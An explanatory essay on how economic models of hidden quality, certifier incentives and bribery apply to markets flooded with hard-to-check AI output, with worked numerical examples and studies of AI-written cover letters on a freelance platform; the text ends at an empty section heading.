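# Does a flood of AI output that buyers cannot check raise the value of trusted certifiers?

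## What certifiers do and why buyers need them

A certifier is a third party that examines a product, a seller or a claim and tells buyers what it found. Auditors, rating agencies and peer reviewers at scientific journals are all certifiers. Their certificates may be grades, badges, reports, ranks or signatures. Buyers want certificates when sellers know more about the product than they do. Someone shopping for a used car can see the paint and the mileage but not the state of the gearbox, so they pay a mechanic to inspect it or go to a dealer whose cars come with an inspection report.

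AI has made text, images, software and claims about software easy to produce, but checking them often still takes time and expertise. Buyers may therefore rely more on third parties who vouch for quality, and a trusted name may become more valuable. But certifiers may also receive more submissions than they can handle, impostors may copy their badges, or sellers may buy their approval. Economists have studied the problem of buyers who can't easily judge quality since 1970, mostly in the markets for used cars and repairs, and their models are a good guide to what to examine.

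### Search, experience and credence goods

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a jacket, before paying for it, but can judge an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

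Repairs are the standard example. When a car starts again after a visit to the garage, the owner knows that the fault has gone, but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it or whether the mechanic really fitted the part on the bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from the old advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. This guards against paying for a replacement that never happened, but it guards against an unnecessary one only if the owner can judge the wear on the old part. The paper cites a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. The Swiss gap could partly reflect differences in health or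 in willingness to have surgery, but it is what one would expect if expert customers are harder to fool.

Different kinds of AI output fall into different classes. A program that draws a chart from a spreadsheet is close to a search good, since the user can run it and look at the result. The program's security is a credence quality, because the program may run for years with a hole that nobody has noticed. Legal advice is also a credence good, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats expert advice from language models as one. A client who signs a contract drafted by AI may never learn that a clause was weak, because the dispute that would test it may never arise. A claim that an AI model is safe is even harder to judge, since a dangerous model that fails rarely can go a year without incident, just as a safe one would.

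*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators found customers first because their output is easy to check. A person can judge a picture at a glance, for example. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result rises because experts are scarce and mistakes on longer tasks take longer to surface. For some tasks, checking remains technically possible but comes to cost more than it is worth, so firms deploy the output unchecked. The model implies that buyers would most want someone else to do the checking on these tasks, though it is theoretical and the trend need not hold for every kind of work.

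### How good sellers leave the market

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars) that hidden quality can drive good sellers out of a market altogether, which does more harm than the occasional bad purchase.

Suppose five people have cars to sell, worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 to their owners, and buyers value each car at a fifth more than its owner does. If buyers could see quality, all five cars would sell, for a total gain of $6,000. They can't, so they offer the same price for any car, and at most $7,200, which is what the average car is worth to them. The owners of the two best cars refuse. Buyers work out that only the three worst remain, worth $4,800 to them on average, and lower their offer. The owner of the $6,000 car then withdraws. The average drops to $3,600, so the owner of the $4,000 car withdraws too, and only the worst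 car sells, for a gain of $400.

In Akerlof's own version, car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value a car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars have quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at only three quarters of *p*, so they won't pay *p*. No car sells at any price, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it prevents as well as what cheated buyers lose.

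He also listed institutions that counteract this problem. A guarantee puts the risk of a bad car on the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. Licences and diplomas certify workers' skills. But guarantees and brands work only if the customer eventually notices poor quality. With a credence good the customer may never notice, so buyers have to rely more on third parties to assess quality. A buyer who can't judge the good, however, usually can't judge the certifier's work on it either.

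### Certificates of quality, process and origin

Certifiers vouch for different things, and buyers easily confuse them. A certificate of quality covers how good an item is. For example, a laboratory might test a heater and certify that it meets the electrical standard. A certificate of process covers how the seller works. An auditor might confirm that a software firm restricts access to customer data and records who looks at it, without examining any particular piece of the firm's software. Good procedures make good products more likely, but a firm can follow all of them and still ship a faulty program.

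A certificate of origin, or provenance certificate, records where an item came from or how it was made, but does not assure buyers that the item is good or true. A photograph may carry reliable proof that it came from a particular camera and still appear under a false caption. *AI-generated lemons*, an early application of Akerlof's argument to AI text in scientific journals and on social media, proposes using a credible signal of the creator's authenticity to identify human writing. That would help readers who care about human authorship for its own sake, but readers who want a sound paper would still need someone to check the science, since people write bad papers too.

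A certificate of quality covers only the qualities that the certifier examined. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) simulates a market in which people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. A simple accuracy badge can reduce the adoption of bad systems if low-accuracy labels reliably flag them. But some bad systems in this market are accurate and fall short on a second dimension, which an accuracy badge does not cover.

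### Who pays the certifier

Under seller-pays, usually called issuer-pays in credit ratings, the examined party chooses and pays the certifier. Under buyer-pays, the people who rely on the certificate pay for it. Under public funding, taxpayers cover some or all of the cost.

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, found that whether the seller or the buyer pays for certification matters even if the certifier always tells the truth, because sellers use certificates to signal quality and buyers use them to inspect it.

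An example with made-up numbers that fit their model shows the difference. One car in four is good. A good car is worth $12,000 to a buyer and $7,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and nothing to its owner. An unexamined car is therefore worth $6,000 to a buyer on average, and owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The example then adds a single inspector, who for simplicity can examine a car at no cost.

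If sellers pay for inspection, the owner of a good car buys a report and sells for $12,000. The owner of a bad car doesn't buy one, so buyers infer that the car is bad and pay $4,000. Every car sells for what it is worth, and buyers learn the quality even of uninspected cars. The inspector can charge $5,000, the entire gain from trading a good car, and earns an average of $1,250 per car on the market.

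If buyers pay for the inspection, they learn nothing from a missing report, since the seller didn't decide whether to get one. Owners of good cars ask a high price instead, and some owners of bad cars bluff by asking the same. If buyers inspected every expensive car, nobody would bluff and the inspections would be wasted money, but if they never inspected, every owner of a bad car would bluff. So some owners of bad cars bluff, and buyers inspect some of the expensive cars. The inspector sells most when buyers are most unsure, and the most profitable fee, $2,000, makes them as unsure as possible. Good cars go on sale at $8,000 and a third of bad-car owners ask the same, so a car at that price is as likely to be bad as good. Buyers inspect half of the cars at that price. One in eight of all cars goes unsold because an inspection exposes the bluff, and another one in eight sells for $8,000 when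 it is worth $4,000. The inspector earns an average of $500 per car, counting the cars that aren't inspected.

Seller-pays thus gives buyers more information and the certifier more profit, which would explain why commercial certifiers so often choose it. Stahl and Strausz report that in the car industry, the supplier requests the test of a new part in about 80 per cent of cases. They also explain why it is fair to assume that testers there are honest. Faults in a part show up later, so a tester who cheats is likely to be found out. That reasoning does not apply to credence goods. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave capture, in which a certifier serves the party it examines, out of their model. They conclude that a move to buyer-pays makes sense only if capture is significantly worse under seller-pays. Whether it is worse has to be determined separately for each market.

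Subsidies can make buyer-pays certification work better than seller-pays. Stahl and Strausz show that buyer-pays does better when the price is low enough, because occasional inspection is enough to keep sellers of bad goods honest, whereas under seller-pays every good seller has to pay for a test. Stiftung Warentest in Germany, Which? in Britain and Consumer Reports in the United States test products and sell the results to consumers, and their magazines carry no advertising from producers. All three are non-profit, and subsidies or donations can let them charge less than their tests cost. Independence from sellers also depends on how a certifier gets the products it tests. Stiftung Warentest used to order them from manufacturers, but found that the manufacturers were tampering with them and now buys them in shops.

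### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

A truthful certifier can still disclose very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a range of settings a monopolist certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, yet can capture a large share of the gains from trade. Suppose the certifier approves anyone who pays. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate is the worst on the market, so all the other sellers pay for one. Because nearly every seller is certified, buyers learn almost nothing from a certificate and offer an average price, most of which goes to the certifier as its fee. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

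Voluntary certificates tend to be coarse. *Coarse Grades* points out that Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-testing firm, typically keeps its exact test results confidential and publishes only a pass or a fail. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the expected energy cost. Coarse certificates can still be useful. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that when sellers can choose how good to make their product, a certifier's presence gives them reason to make it better, though not as good as it would be if buyers could see quality for themselves.

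Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, refine this account by separating what the seller already knows from what only a test can discover. Seeking a certificate for a used car reveals the owner's private opinion of it, but the test may also tell the owner something new, such as a precise measurement of tyre wear. In their worked example, sellers' estimates of the probability that their product is good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers order more when they are more confident, so a sale is worth θ² if the buyer shares the seller's estimate θ.

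| What a monopoly certifier provides | Certifier's profit | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| The same empty certificate for everyone | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A menu of fees that reveals each seller's estimate, with no testing | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A full test for every seller | 0 | 1/2 |

The menu works because each seller's choice of fee is public. A seller who pays more looks more confident and gets a better price, but the fee rises by exactly as much, so nobody gains by overclaiming. Confident sellers expect to pass a real test and would pay well for one, while sellers with almost no hope of passing would pay almost nothing. If the certifier offers doubtful sellers a real test cheaply, confident sellers will want that deal too, and the certifier has to leave them part of the gain. It therefore gets sellers to reveal everything they already know but limits testing, and in this example it does none.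 If the sale is worth θ³ instead, so that certainty matters more, the certifier fully tests only the products of sellers who put their chances above three in four, and gives the rest a weaker test.

The result depends on a monopolist who charges a flat fee. A certifier that could charge only for favourable results would test everything, but regulators often forbid such fees because they invite manipulation. The finding is still directly relevant to AI, because a developer may not know how its own model behaves in rare situations and buyers lack new test evidence. Celik and Strausz suggest minimum standards for tests, but caution that tougher tests may discourage weaker sellers from applying. They also interpret inflated ratings as a symptom of thin testing rather than manipulation. Since their certifier cannot lie, the model shows that inflation can arise without dishonesty, but not how much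 of the inflation in real markets arises that way.

### Demand for certificates and the honesty of certifiers

Whether a flood of uncheckable output raises demand for certificates is a separate question from whether certifiers stay honest and accurate. Lizzeri's monopolist collects large fees for a certificate that carries almost no information, so a thriving certification business is weak evidence that buyers are learning much. Demand shows up in the certificate premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for an item because it carries a certificate, compared with a market that has no certifier. Accuracy is measured by the false pass rate, the share of bad items that the certifier wrongly approves. Fees and sales don't reveal this rate, so someone usually has to examine the approved items again. A certifier that weighs today's fee against its future reputation has more reason to be careful if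 it expects that second examination.

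## How a flood changes a certificate's value and the certifier's incentive to cheat

A flood of AI output affects both what buyers will pay for a certificate and what the certifier can gain by selling a false one. To work out the price, suppose a good item is worth 1 to a buyer and a bad one 0, and a share *g* of all items is good. Every seller submits their items to a certifier, who passes all the good ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the bad ones.

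In a market without a certifier, buyers can't tell the items apart and pay *g*. With a certifier, a certified item is worth the share of certified items that really are good:

*g* / (*g* + 0.05(1 − *g*))

| Share of good items | Price with no certifier | Value of a certified item | Certificate premium | Premium per item examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
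| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

When half of the items are good, buyers do tolerably well by choosing blindly, and a certificate adds 0.45. When one in ten is good, a blind choice is nearly worthless, and a certificate adds 0.59. This premium peaks at 0.63, when about 18 per cent of items are good. Below that share, the premium shrinks as wrongly certified items make up more of what the certifier passes. If 1,000 good items compete with 99,000 bad ones, the certifier passes all the good items and 4,950 bad ones, so a buyer who trusts the certificate gets a bad item about five times out of six.

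The last column shows the premium per item examined, including rejects, which falls from the start. When one item in a hundred is good, the certifier examines 17 items for each certificate it issues, and an examination that costs more than 1 per cent of a good item's value uses up the whole premium. The price of certificates can therefore rise while examining items becomes unprofitable.

To make a certificate as reliable at *g* = 0.01 as it was at *g* = 0.5, the certifier would have to cut its false pass rate from 5 per cent to about one bad item in 2,000. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, describe the same effect as a contamination trap. They model an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that pass a verifier and trains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, genuine new ones become rarer, and an error rate that was harmless at first can let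 in false results faster than true ones.

*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) applies the formula to auditors who approve every healthy firm and some unhealthy ones. Investors act on an approval only if enough of the auditor's clients are healthy. Suppose the auditor wrongly approves 5 per cent of unhealthy firms, and a bad investment loses as much as a good one gains. Then at least 4.8 per cent of the clients must be healthy. If a bad investment loses ten times as much as a good one gains, at least a third must be healthy. Below the minimum, nobody invests, whatever the auditor reports. Looser standards raise the minimum, so relaxing audits in a slump makes it harder to win investors back. By the same logic, a certifier who responds to a flood by checking each item less carefully needs a larger share of good items just as that share is falling.

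These calculations assume that every seller submits, which is realistic only if submitting is almost free. A bad item has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so a non-refundable fee of 0.05 would deter everyone who knows their item is bad. At a fee of 0.04, these sellers would submit only until the value of a certified item fell to 0.8, however many of them there were. A fee is less effective at deterring sellers who wrongly believe their work is good, and it may exclude sellers who have good items but little money.

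### When honesty pays

The analysis so far assumes that the certifier makes only honest mistakes. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) worked out when concern for its reputation is enough to stop a certifier from taking bribes. In the model, one seller arrives each period with one item. Its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay exactly that amount. The certifier can measure quality perfectly at a cost *c* and charges a fee *p*. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the item (an experience good), and they never again trust a certifier who has lied.

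A seller with an honest certificate receives the item's quality minus the fee *p*. A seller without one receives the average quality of uncertified items. A seller whose quality is 2*p* does equally well either way, because uncertified items then range in quality from 0 to 2*p* and sell for *p*, which is also what this seller would keep after paying the fee. All sellers with higher quality, a share 1 − 2*p* of the total, buy certificates. The certifier earns *p* − *c* per certificate, so its expected profit per period is (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*).

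Before examining the item, the certifier can instead offer to certify it at the top quality of 1. A seller who would otherwise go uncertified and receive *p* gains 1 − *p* from the lie and will pay up to that amount. A bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the seller, for example if it is paid as a consulting contract. If each unit paid is worth *L* to the certifier, the largest bribe is worth *L*(1 − *p*). Strausz shows that the offer at this highest price is the most dangerous, although more sellers would accept a lower price.

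Against the bribe stands the loss of all future business. The discount factor *D* is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth to the certifier today. The profits of all future periods together are worth *D*/(1 − *D*) times the profit of one period. Honesty therefore pays if

*D*(1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *D*) ≥ *L*(1 − *p*)

If checking costs 0.05 and the certifier receives the full bribe (*L* = 1), an honest monopolist's most profitable fee is 0.275. At that fee, 45 per cent of sellers buy certificates and the certifier earns about 0.10 per period. The largest bribe is 0.725, or about seven periods' profit, so the certifier stays honest only if its discount factor is at least 0.88. A certifier with a one in five chance of going out of business each period has a discount factor of at most 0.8 and would take the bribe.

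Low fees make honesty harder to sustain because they leave the certifier with little to lose. At a fee of 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.96. Strausz also found that an impatient certifier may need to charge more than the most profitable fee to stay honest. A higher fee leaves better items in the uncertified pool, so their price rises and sellers gain less from a false certificate. In this example, the fee that best sustains honesty, 0.31, lowers the threshold by less than 0.003, which is much less than low fees can raise it.

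Strausz also finds that honest certification is easier to sustain when the market is concentrated. If two certifiers split the work equally, each has half as much future profit to lose by taking the same bribe, and at a fee of 0.275 the threshold rises from 0.88 to 0.93. Certifiers who compete on price undercut one another until they reach the lowest fee at which buyers still believe they are honest. At that fee, only a certifier who serves the whole market has enough future profit at stake to refuse bribes, so competition ends in a monopoly. The model leaves out rating shopping because each seller uses at most one certifier.

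The same logic explains why sellers hire an outsider instead of vouching for themselves. If several sellers take turns, each waits for its next sale, while the certifier earns from all of them. With the numbers above, once there are four or more sellers, the certifier can stay honest at lower discount factors than they can. This advantage depends on the certifier taking only one seller's bribe at a time.

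Strausz concluded that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 could make auditors either less or more likely to take bribes. The Act separated auditing from consulting in the United States after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved false accounts at the energy company Enron. Consulting contracts are a convenient way to pay an auditor for a favourable report, so the separation should make bribery less efficient. But it also removes future income that an auditor would lose if caught, which leaves the auditor with less reason to refuse a bribe. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the consulting income was a disguised bribe.

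A certifier can also protect its honesty by giving less detailed grades. Lizzeri's monopolist disclosed little because that was profitable, but Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* finds that vague certificates can also guard against bribery. In its example, an item's quality is 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.5 and 1 are equally likely. If the certifier reports exact quality, the owner of a worthless item would pay up to 1 for the top grade. If every item above 0 gets the same certificate, that certificate is worth 0.75, and nobody will pay more than that for a false one. The certifier's ordinary profit is the same in both cases. Under the paper's formula and stated costs, the lowest discount factor that supports honesty falls from 0.88 to 0.84 (the paper prints 0.84 and 0.80, which its stated costs do not produce).

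Pollrich and Wagner conclude that a rule forcing rating agencies to publish finer grades could make bribery worse. A vaguer certificate leaves buyers unable to tell an item of quality 0.5 from one of quality 1, so it is worthwhile only where exact grades would not be credible.

### More business and weaker detection

A flood brings certifiers more business, which in Strausz's model should make them more honest. But it may also make false certificates harder to discover. The following extension is an illustration and not part of Strausz's paper. Suppose *n* sellers arrive in each period, and a false certificate comes to light with probability *d*. The future profit at stake is *n* times larger, but a certifier who cheats loses it only with probability *d*:

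*n* × *d* × *D*(1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *D*) ≥ *L*(1 − *p*)

*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) treats imperfect detection similarly. In its model of an online market with both seller reputations and third-party grading, the limit on what a seller's reputation can secure shrinks in proportion as the chance of detection falls. The table uses the same fee, checking cost and bribe efficiency as before.

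| Jobs per period | False certificates sold at once | Detection probability | Lowest discount factor for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

With ten times the jobs and certain detection, even a very impatient certifier stays honest, because a bribe is worth little compared with the future business it would lose. But the number of jobs, *n*, and the probability of detection, *d*, affect the incentive to cheat only through their product. If *d* falls to 0.05, the product is 0.5, and the certifier has more reason to cheat than it had with a single job and certain detection, when the product was 1.

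Higher volume also stops deterring cheating if the certifier can sell many false certificates before anyone notices. With ten jobs, the certifier then collects ten bribes while risking ten times the future profit, so the threshold returns to 0.88. The last row assumes that the ten false certificates are exposed together or not at all, as might happen if the certifier used one faulty method for all of them. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 40 per cent and the threshold would be 0.95.

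Cheating in bulk does happen. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unsound tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, and the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002 as a result. The laboratory apparently cheated mainly to save money on testing, just as a certifier in the model saves the cost of the examination when it sells a false certificate.

Detection is especially weak for credence goods, because their buyers cannot discover a lie by using the item, as buyers in Strausz's model can. Even if intruders break into a company's certified software, they may have exploited a flaw that a careful examiner would also have missed. Exposing a lie then depends on a back-check, a whistleblower or a lawsuit, and most certificates are never subject to any of these.

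Delay weakens the threat further. At a discount factor of 0.88, a loss ten periods away counts for 28 per cent as much as an immediate one. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier of environmental quality, which buyers cannot observe, and finds that the certifier has a stronger incentive to mislead them when it puts more weight on its own revenue.

Honest mistakes can also hide cheating. In the first example, when half of all items were good, fewer than 5 per cent of certified items were bad, so a run of bad ones would have looked suspicious. When only one item in a hundred is good, honest errors alone make 83 per cent of certified items bad, and a certifier who sells a few extra approvals is hard to tell from an honest one. This problem doesn't arise in Strausz's model, because it assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly and any wrong certificate must therefore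 be deliberate.

### Whether checking keeps up with production

Both the premium and the certifier's honesty depend on what a proper examination costs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect checking to fall behind. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time mistakes take to show, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. Experienced experts check faster because they can foresee how things will turn out, but they also charge more. If an expert works twice as fast as a colleague but charges three times as much an hour, the check costs 50% more.

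Automation may also reduce the future supply of experts, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI now takes over. Catalini, Hui and Wu cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the argument, though a shortage of senior checkers would take years to appear.

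They expect the remaining experts to gather in a few firms with enough capital to insure the work they approve. That would concentrate the market, as in Strausz's model, but for a different reason. Strausz's large certifier is trustworthy because it has more future business to lose, whereas these firms can compensate buyers for faulty work. Buyers of a credence good would still have to discover the fault before they could claim compensation.

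Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect firms that deploy AI to pay for expert checks mainly where they are liable for failures. The effect of liability depends on who bears it. Xu and colleagues found that when firms must buy an audit, competing auditors pass their fines on in higher fees, and accuracy does not improve. Fines on managers who make false statements do improve accuracy.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) describes what happens when checking is no longer worthwhile. Evaluators, such as editors and employers, want to know whether a piece of work rests on years of human learning or came mostly from an AI tool. They inspect it only if the reliability of the inspection, multiplied by the difference in value between the two kinds of work, is at least the cost of inspecting.

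For example, suppose expert work is worth 1, the cheap substitute is worth 0.4, and an inspection costs 0.2. If inspections have a reliability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected gain from inspecting is 0.3, which exceeds the cost, so evaluators inspect. If the substitute starts to look more like expert work and reliability drops to 0.25, the gain is only 0.15 and they stop. All work then earns the same average reward, which is 0.7 if half of it is expert work. Experts whose costs exceed that reward leave, and the market unravels as in Akerlof's model.

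Cao sorts fields by how far this has gone. Clinicians still review AI drafts of hospital discharge summaries because patients' safety is at stake, and lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts have punished colleagues for invented citations. In 2025 the open-source data-transfer project cURL was paying outsiders to report security flaws. About a fifth of that year's reports came from AI, and only about 5 per cent of all reports were valid. At that rate, a reviewer who wrongly accepted 5 per cent of the invalid reports would accept almost as many invalid reports as valid ones. This has gone furthest on platforms such as YouTube, where creators who disclose their use of AI don't lose reach or the right to earn money.

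These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Cao did not measure how much inspection costs or how reliable it is in any of them. The model also assumes that expert work is better than AI output. Cao accepts that replacing costlier human work may be efficient where AI output is just as good and people simply consume it. A certifier could then still vouch that a human made the work, but would have no difference in quality to report.

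An evaluator who gives up checking may become a certifier's customer. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each new reader of a scientific paper has to repeat the work of verifying it. A certifier can do that work once for all of them. In the first example, with one good item in a hundred, an examination was worth only about 0.01 to a single buyer. If a thousand people were each considering the same program, one examination could be worth almost 10 to them together. A flood therefore creates more opportunity for certifiers of widely used software, research papers and AI models than for certifiers of things that only one person will use, such as a report for a single client.

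The opposing view is that AI will make checking easy as well. Some answers are already easier to check than to produce. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems in physics and biology. When asked to find stretches of DNA that a cell could read as a gene, the models almost never produced a correct answer, but several could tell valid answers from invalid ones. But on problems about networks of electrical resistors, models that failed to reconstruct the problem also made systematic mistakes in checking, even after working at length.

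*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking every step made a coding agent 2.1 to 3.9 times as expensive to run, while checking only selected steps could bring the cost close to that of an unchecked agent. Because the agent is software, even checking every step may cost much less than an engineer's time.

The gap is wider for news. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write 5,880 false or misleading articles and used an AI agent with web search to check claims. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. Some articles cited real institutions for claims that the agent could not settle without an expert or unpublished data. But a certifier's business depends on how the cost of checking compares with what a correct answer is worth to buyers. Writing an article costs almost nothing, so even a check that costs 169 times as much may be worth buying.

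Cheaper checking has only a modest direct effect on the certifier's honesty. If the checking cost in Strausz's example fell from 0.05 to zero and the fee stayed the same, the threshold would drop from 0.88 to 0.85. Cheaper checking would help far more if outsiders used it for back-checks. With ten jobs per period and one false certificate at a time, raising the detection probability from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.59. But buyers who can check an item themselves for less than the certifier's fee have no reason to pay for a certificate.

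A back-check adds little if it misses the same faults as the certifier. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that this may happen when one AI system checks another, and that the amount of work that appears verified can then hold steady while its real quality falls. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which proposes certificates for what AI agents can do, lists cross-checking among systems with correlated errors as an unsolved problem. If the certifier and the back-checker rely on the same model, repeating the test a thousand times may expose no more false certificates than running it once.

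## Freelance hiring after AI cover letters

On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs such as building a website, an employer posts a job description and a budget. Workers submit bids with a price and a short cover letter. The employer often messages a few bidders (a callback) and then hires one of them or nobody. When the job is done, the employer and the worker rate each other out of five stars.

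The platform acts as a certifier of workers. It combines each worker's history and reviews into a reputation score and ranks the bids by that score, ignoring the letters and prices. Employers see the ranking and the reviews but not the score itself. Workers pay the platform for memberships that let them bid more often, but they can't seek a higher score from another certifier. The ratings come from employers who have used the work, so a worker with an undeserved score should soon lose it. That safeguard fails for credence qualities, such as a website's security, which employers can't judge even after using the work.

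### Why a tailored letter signalled ability

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a signal separates good sellers from bad ones if it is harder for the bad ones to send. A cover letter that discussed the details of a job took time to write, but workers who grasped the job quickly could write one with less effort.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea on 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade cover letters on engagement with the job and on general qualities such as clear English. Letters that workers had copied almost word for word from their own earlier bids scored zero for engagement.

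Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a cover letter that was one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in price. When the letter's engagement with the job and its general qualities were graded separately, engagement was worth $27 and the general qualities $7. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter. When the same worker spent longer, the letter was better tailored to the job. Workers who spent longer were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Much of a letter's value to employers was that it revealed this effort.

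### One-click letters

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at the click of a button. Only workers with memberships costing at least $8.95 a month could use it, and employers couldn't see who did. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, current version November 2026) examines 5.8 million bids made between January and September 2023 on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. After the launch, about 17 per cent of bids used the tool, and workers sent more than three quarters of those within a minute of clicking.

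Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on letters with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change among workers who had access with the change among workers who didn't. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch, and the design assumes that GPT-4's effect on the two groups had settled by then. Access raised tailoring by 19 per cent, measured by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained most. Access also seemed to raise callbacks by 5 per cent, but that estimate did not hold up under further checks.

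Employers soon gave letters less weight. Across all bids, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent after the launch, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link between the reputation score and callbacks strengthened by 22 per cent. These figures compare the market before and after the launch, without a control group, so they also reflect ChatGPT, GPT-4 and anything else that changed in those months. Still, the details suggest that employers came to distrust letters in general. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 per cent even for bids that did not use the tool. It weakened by 51 per cent among employers who had hired before the launch and by 29 per cent among the rest.

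Galdin and Silbert compared jobs posted before ChatGPT's release with jobs posted after March 2024. The value of a one-standard-deviation improvement in a cover letter fell from $26 to $15, while the value of the same improvement in a reputation score rose from $28 to $46. This is the closest the hiring studies come to measuring a certificate premium. Part of the rise in the value of reputation may come from the ranking of applications, because a place near the top is worth more on a longer list, and the average number of applications per job grew from 29 to 63.

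Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found that the score's link with job offers did not change. Their data end earlier, and they tested whether a worker's chances changed with that worker's own score, whereas Galdin and Silbert compared rival bidders.

Employers had some reason to trust the reputation score. Among hired workers in Galdin and Silbert's data, those with a score 0.1 higher were five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating before ChatGPT and four points more likely afterwards. The change was within the margin of error. Cover letters no longer predicted a five-star rating after ChatGPT. But five-star ratings also feed into the reputation score, so they are not an independent check on it.

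### Who gets hired without informative letters

Cui and colleagues detected no change in the share of jobs that led to a hire, or in wages. The same number of hires can still include more of the wrong people. Galdin and Silbert could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from how workers behaved before ChatGPT. In their model, each worker chooses a price *b* and an amount of effort *e* to maximise

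*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *C*(*e*)

Here *P* is the chance of being hired, estimated from real hiring decisions, and *c* is the lowest pay the worker would accept. *C* is the cost of effort, which is lower for more able workers.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this reveals ability. A worker bids $120 and has a 2 per cent chance of being hired, and each extra dollar on the price would cut that chance by 0.04 percentage points. Asking for a dollar more would gain 2 cents on average but lose 0.04 per cent of the profit from the job. If $120 is the worker's best price, the gain and loss must be equal, so the profit is $50 and the lowest pay the worker would accept is $70. If another minute on the letter would raise the chance of being hired by 0.2 percentage points, that minute is worth 10 cents. A worker who stops after two minutes must therefore consider the effort of a further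 minute equivalent to losing 10 cents. Someone with the same prospects who stops after one minute reached that level of effort sooner, and so has lower ability in the model.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without cover letters, so that employers could judge workers only by price, reputation, country and how soon they applied. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able workers tended to want higher pay, so they lost out when price counted for more, and the average winning bid fell by 5 per cent. Employers were about as well off as before because lower prices made up for weaker workers, but workers' total gains fell by 4 per cent.

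Reputation could not replace cover letters in this simulation. Together with country and time of application, it explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in freelancers' ability. Employers valued a high reputation score at about $87 more than no record, but it gave them different information from the letters.

The 19 and 14 per cent figures are simulation results, not observed changes. "Ability" in the model is whatever makes it easier for a worker to write a tailored letter, which could include having spare time, although workers with higher ability by this measure did finish more jobs with five-star ratings. The simulation also assumes that AI changed only the letters.

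### When AI improves the work as well as the letter

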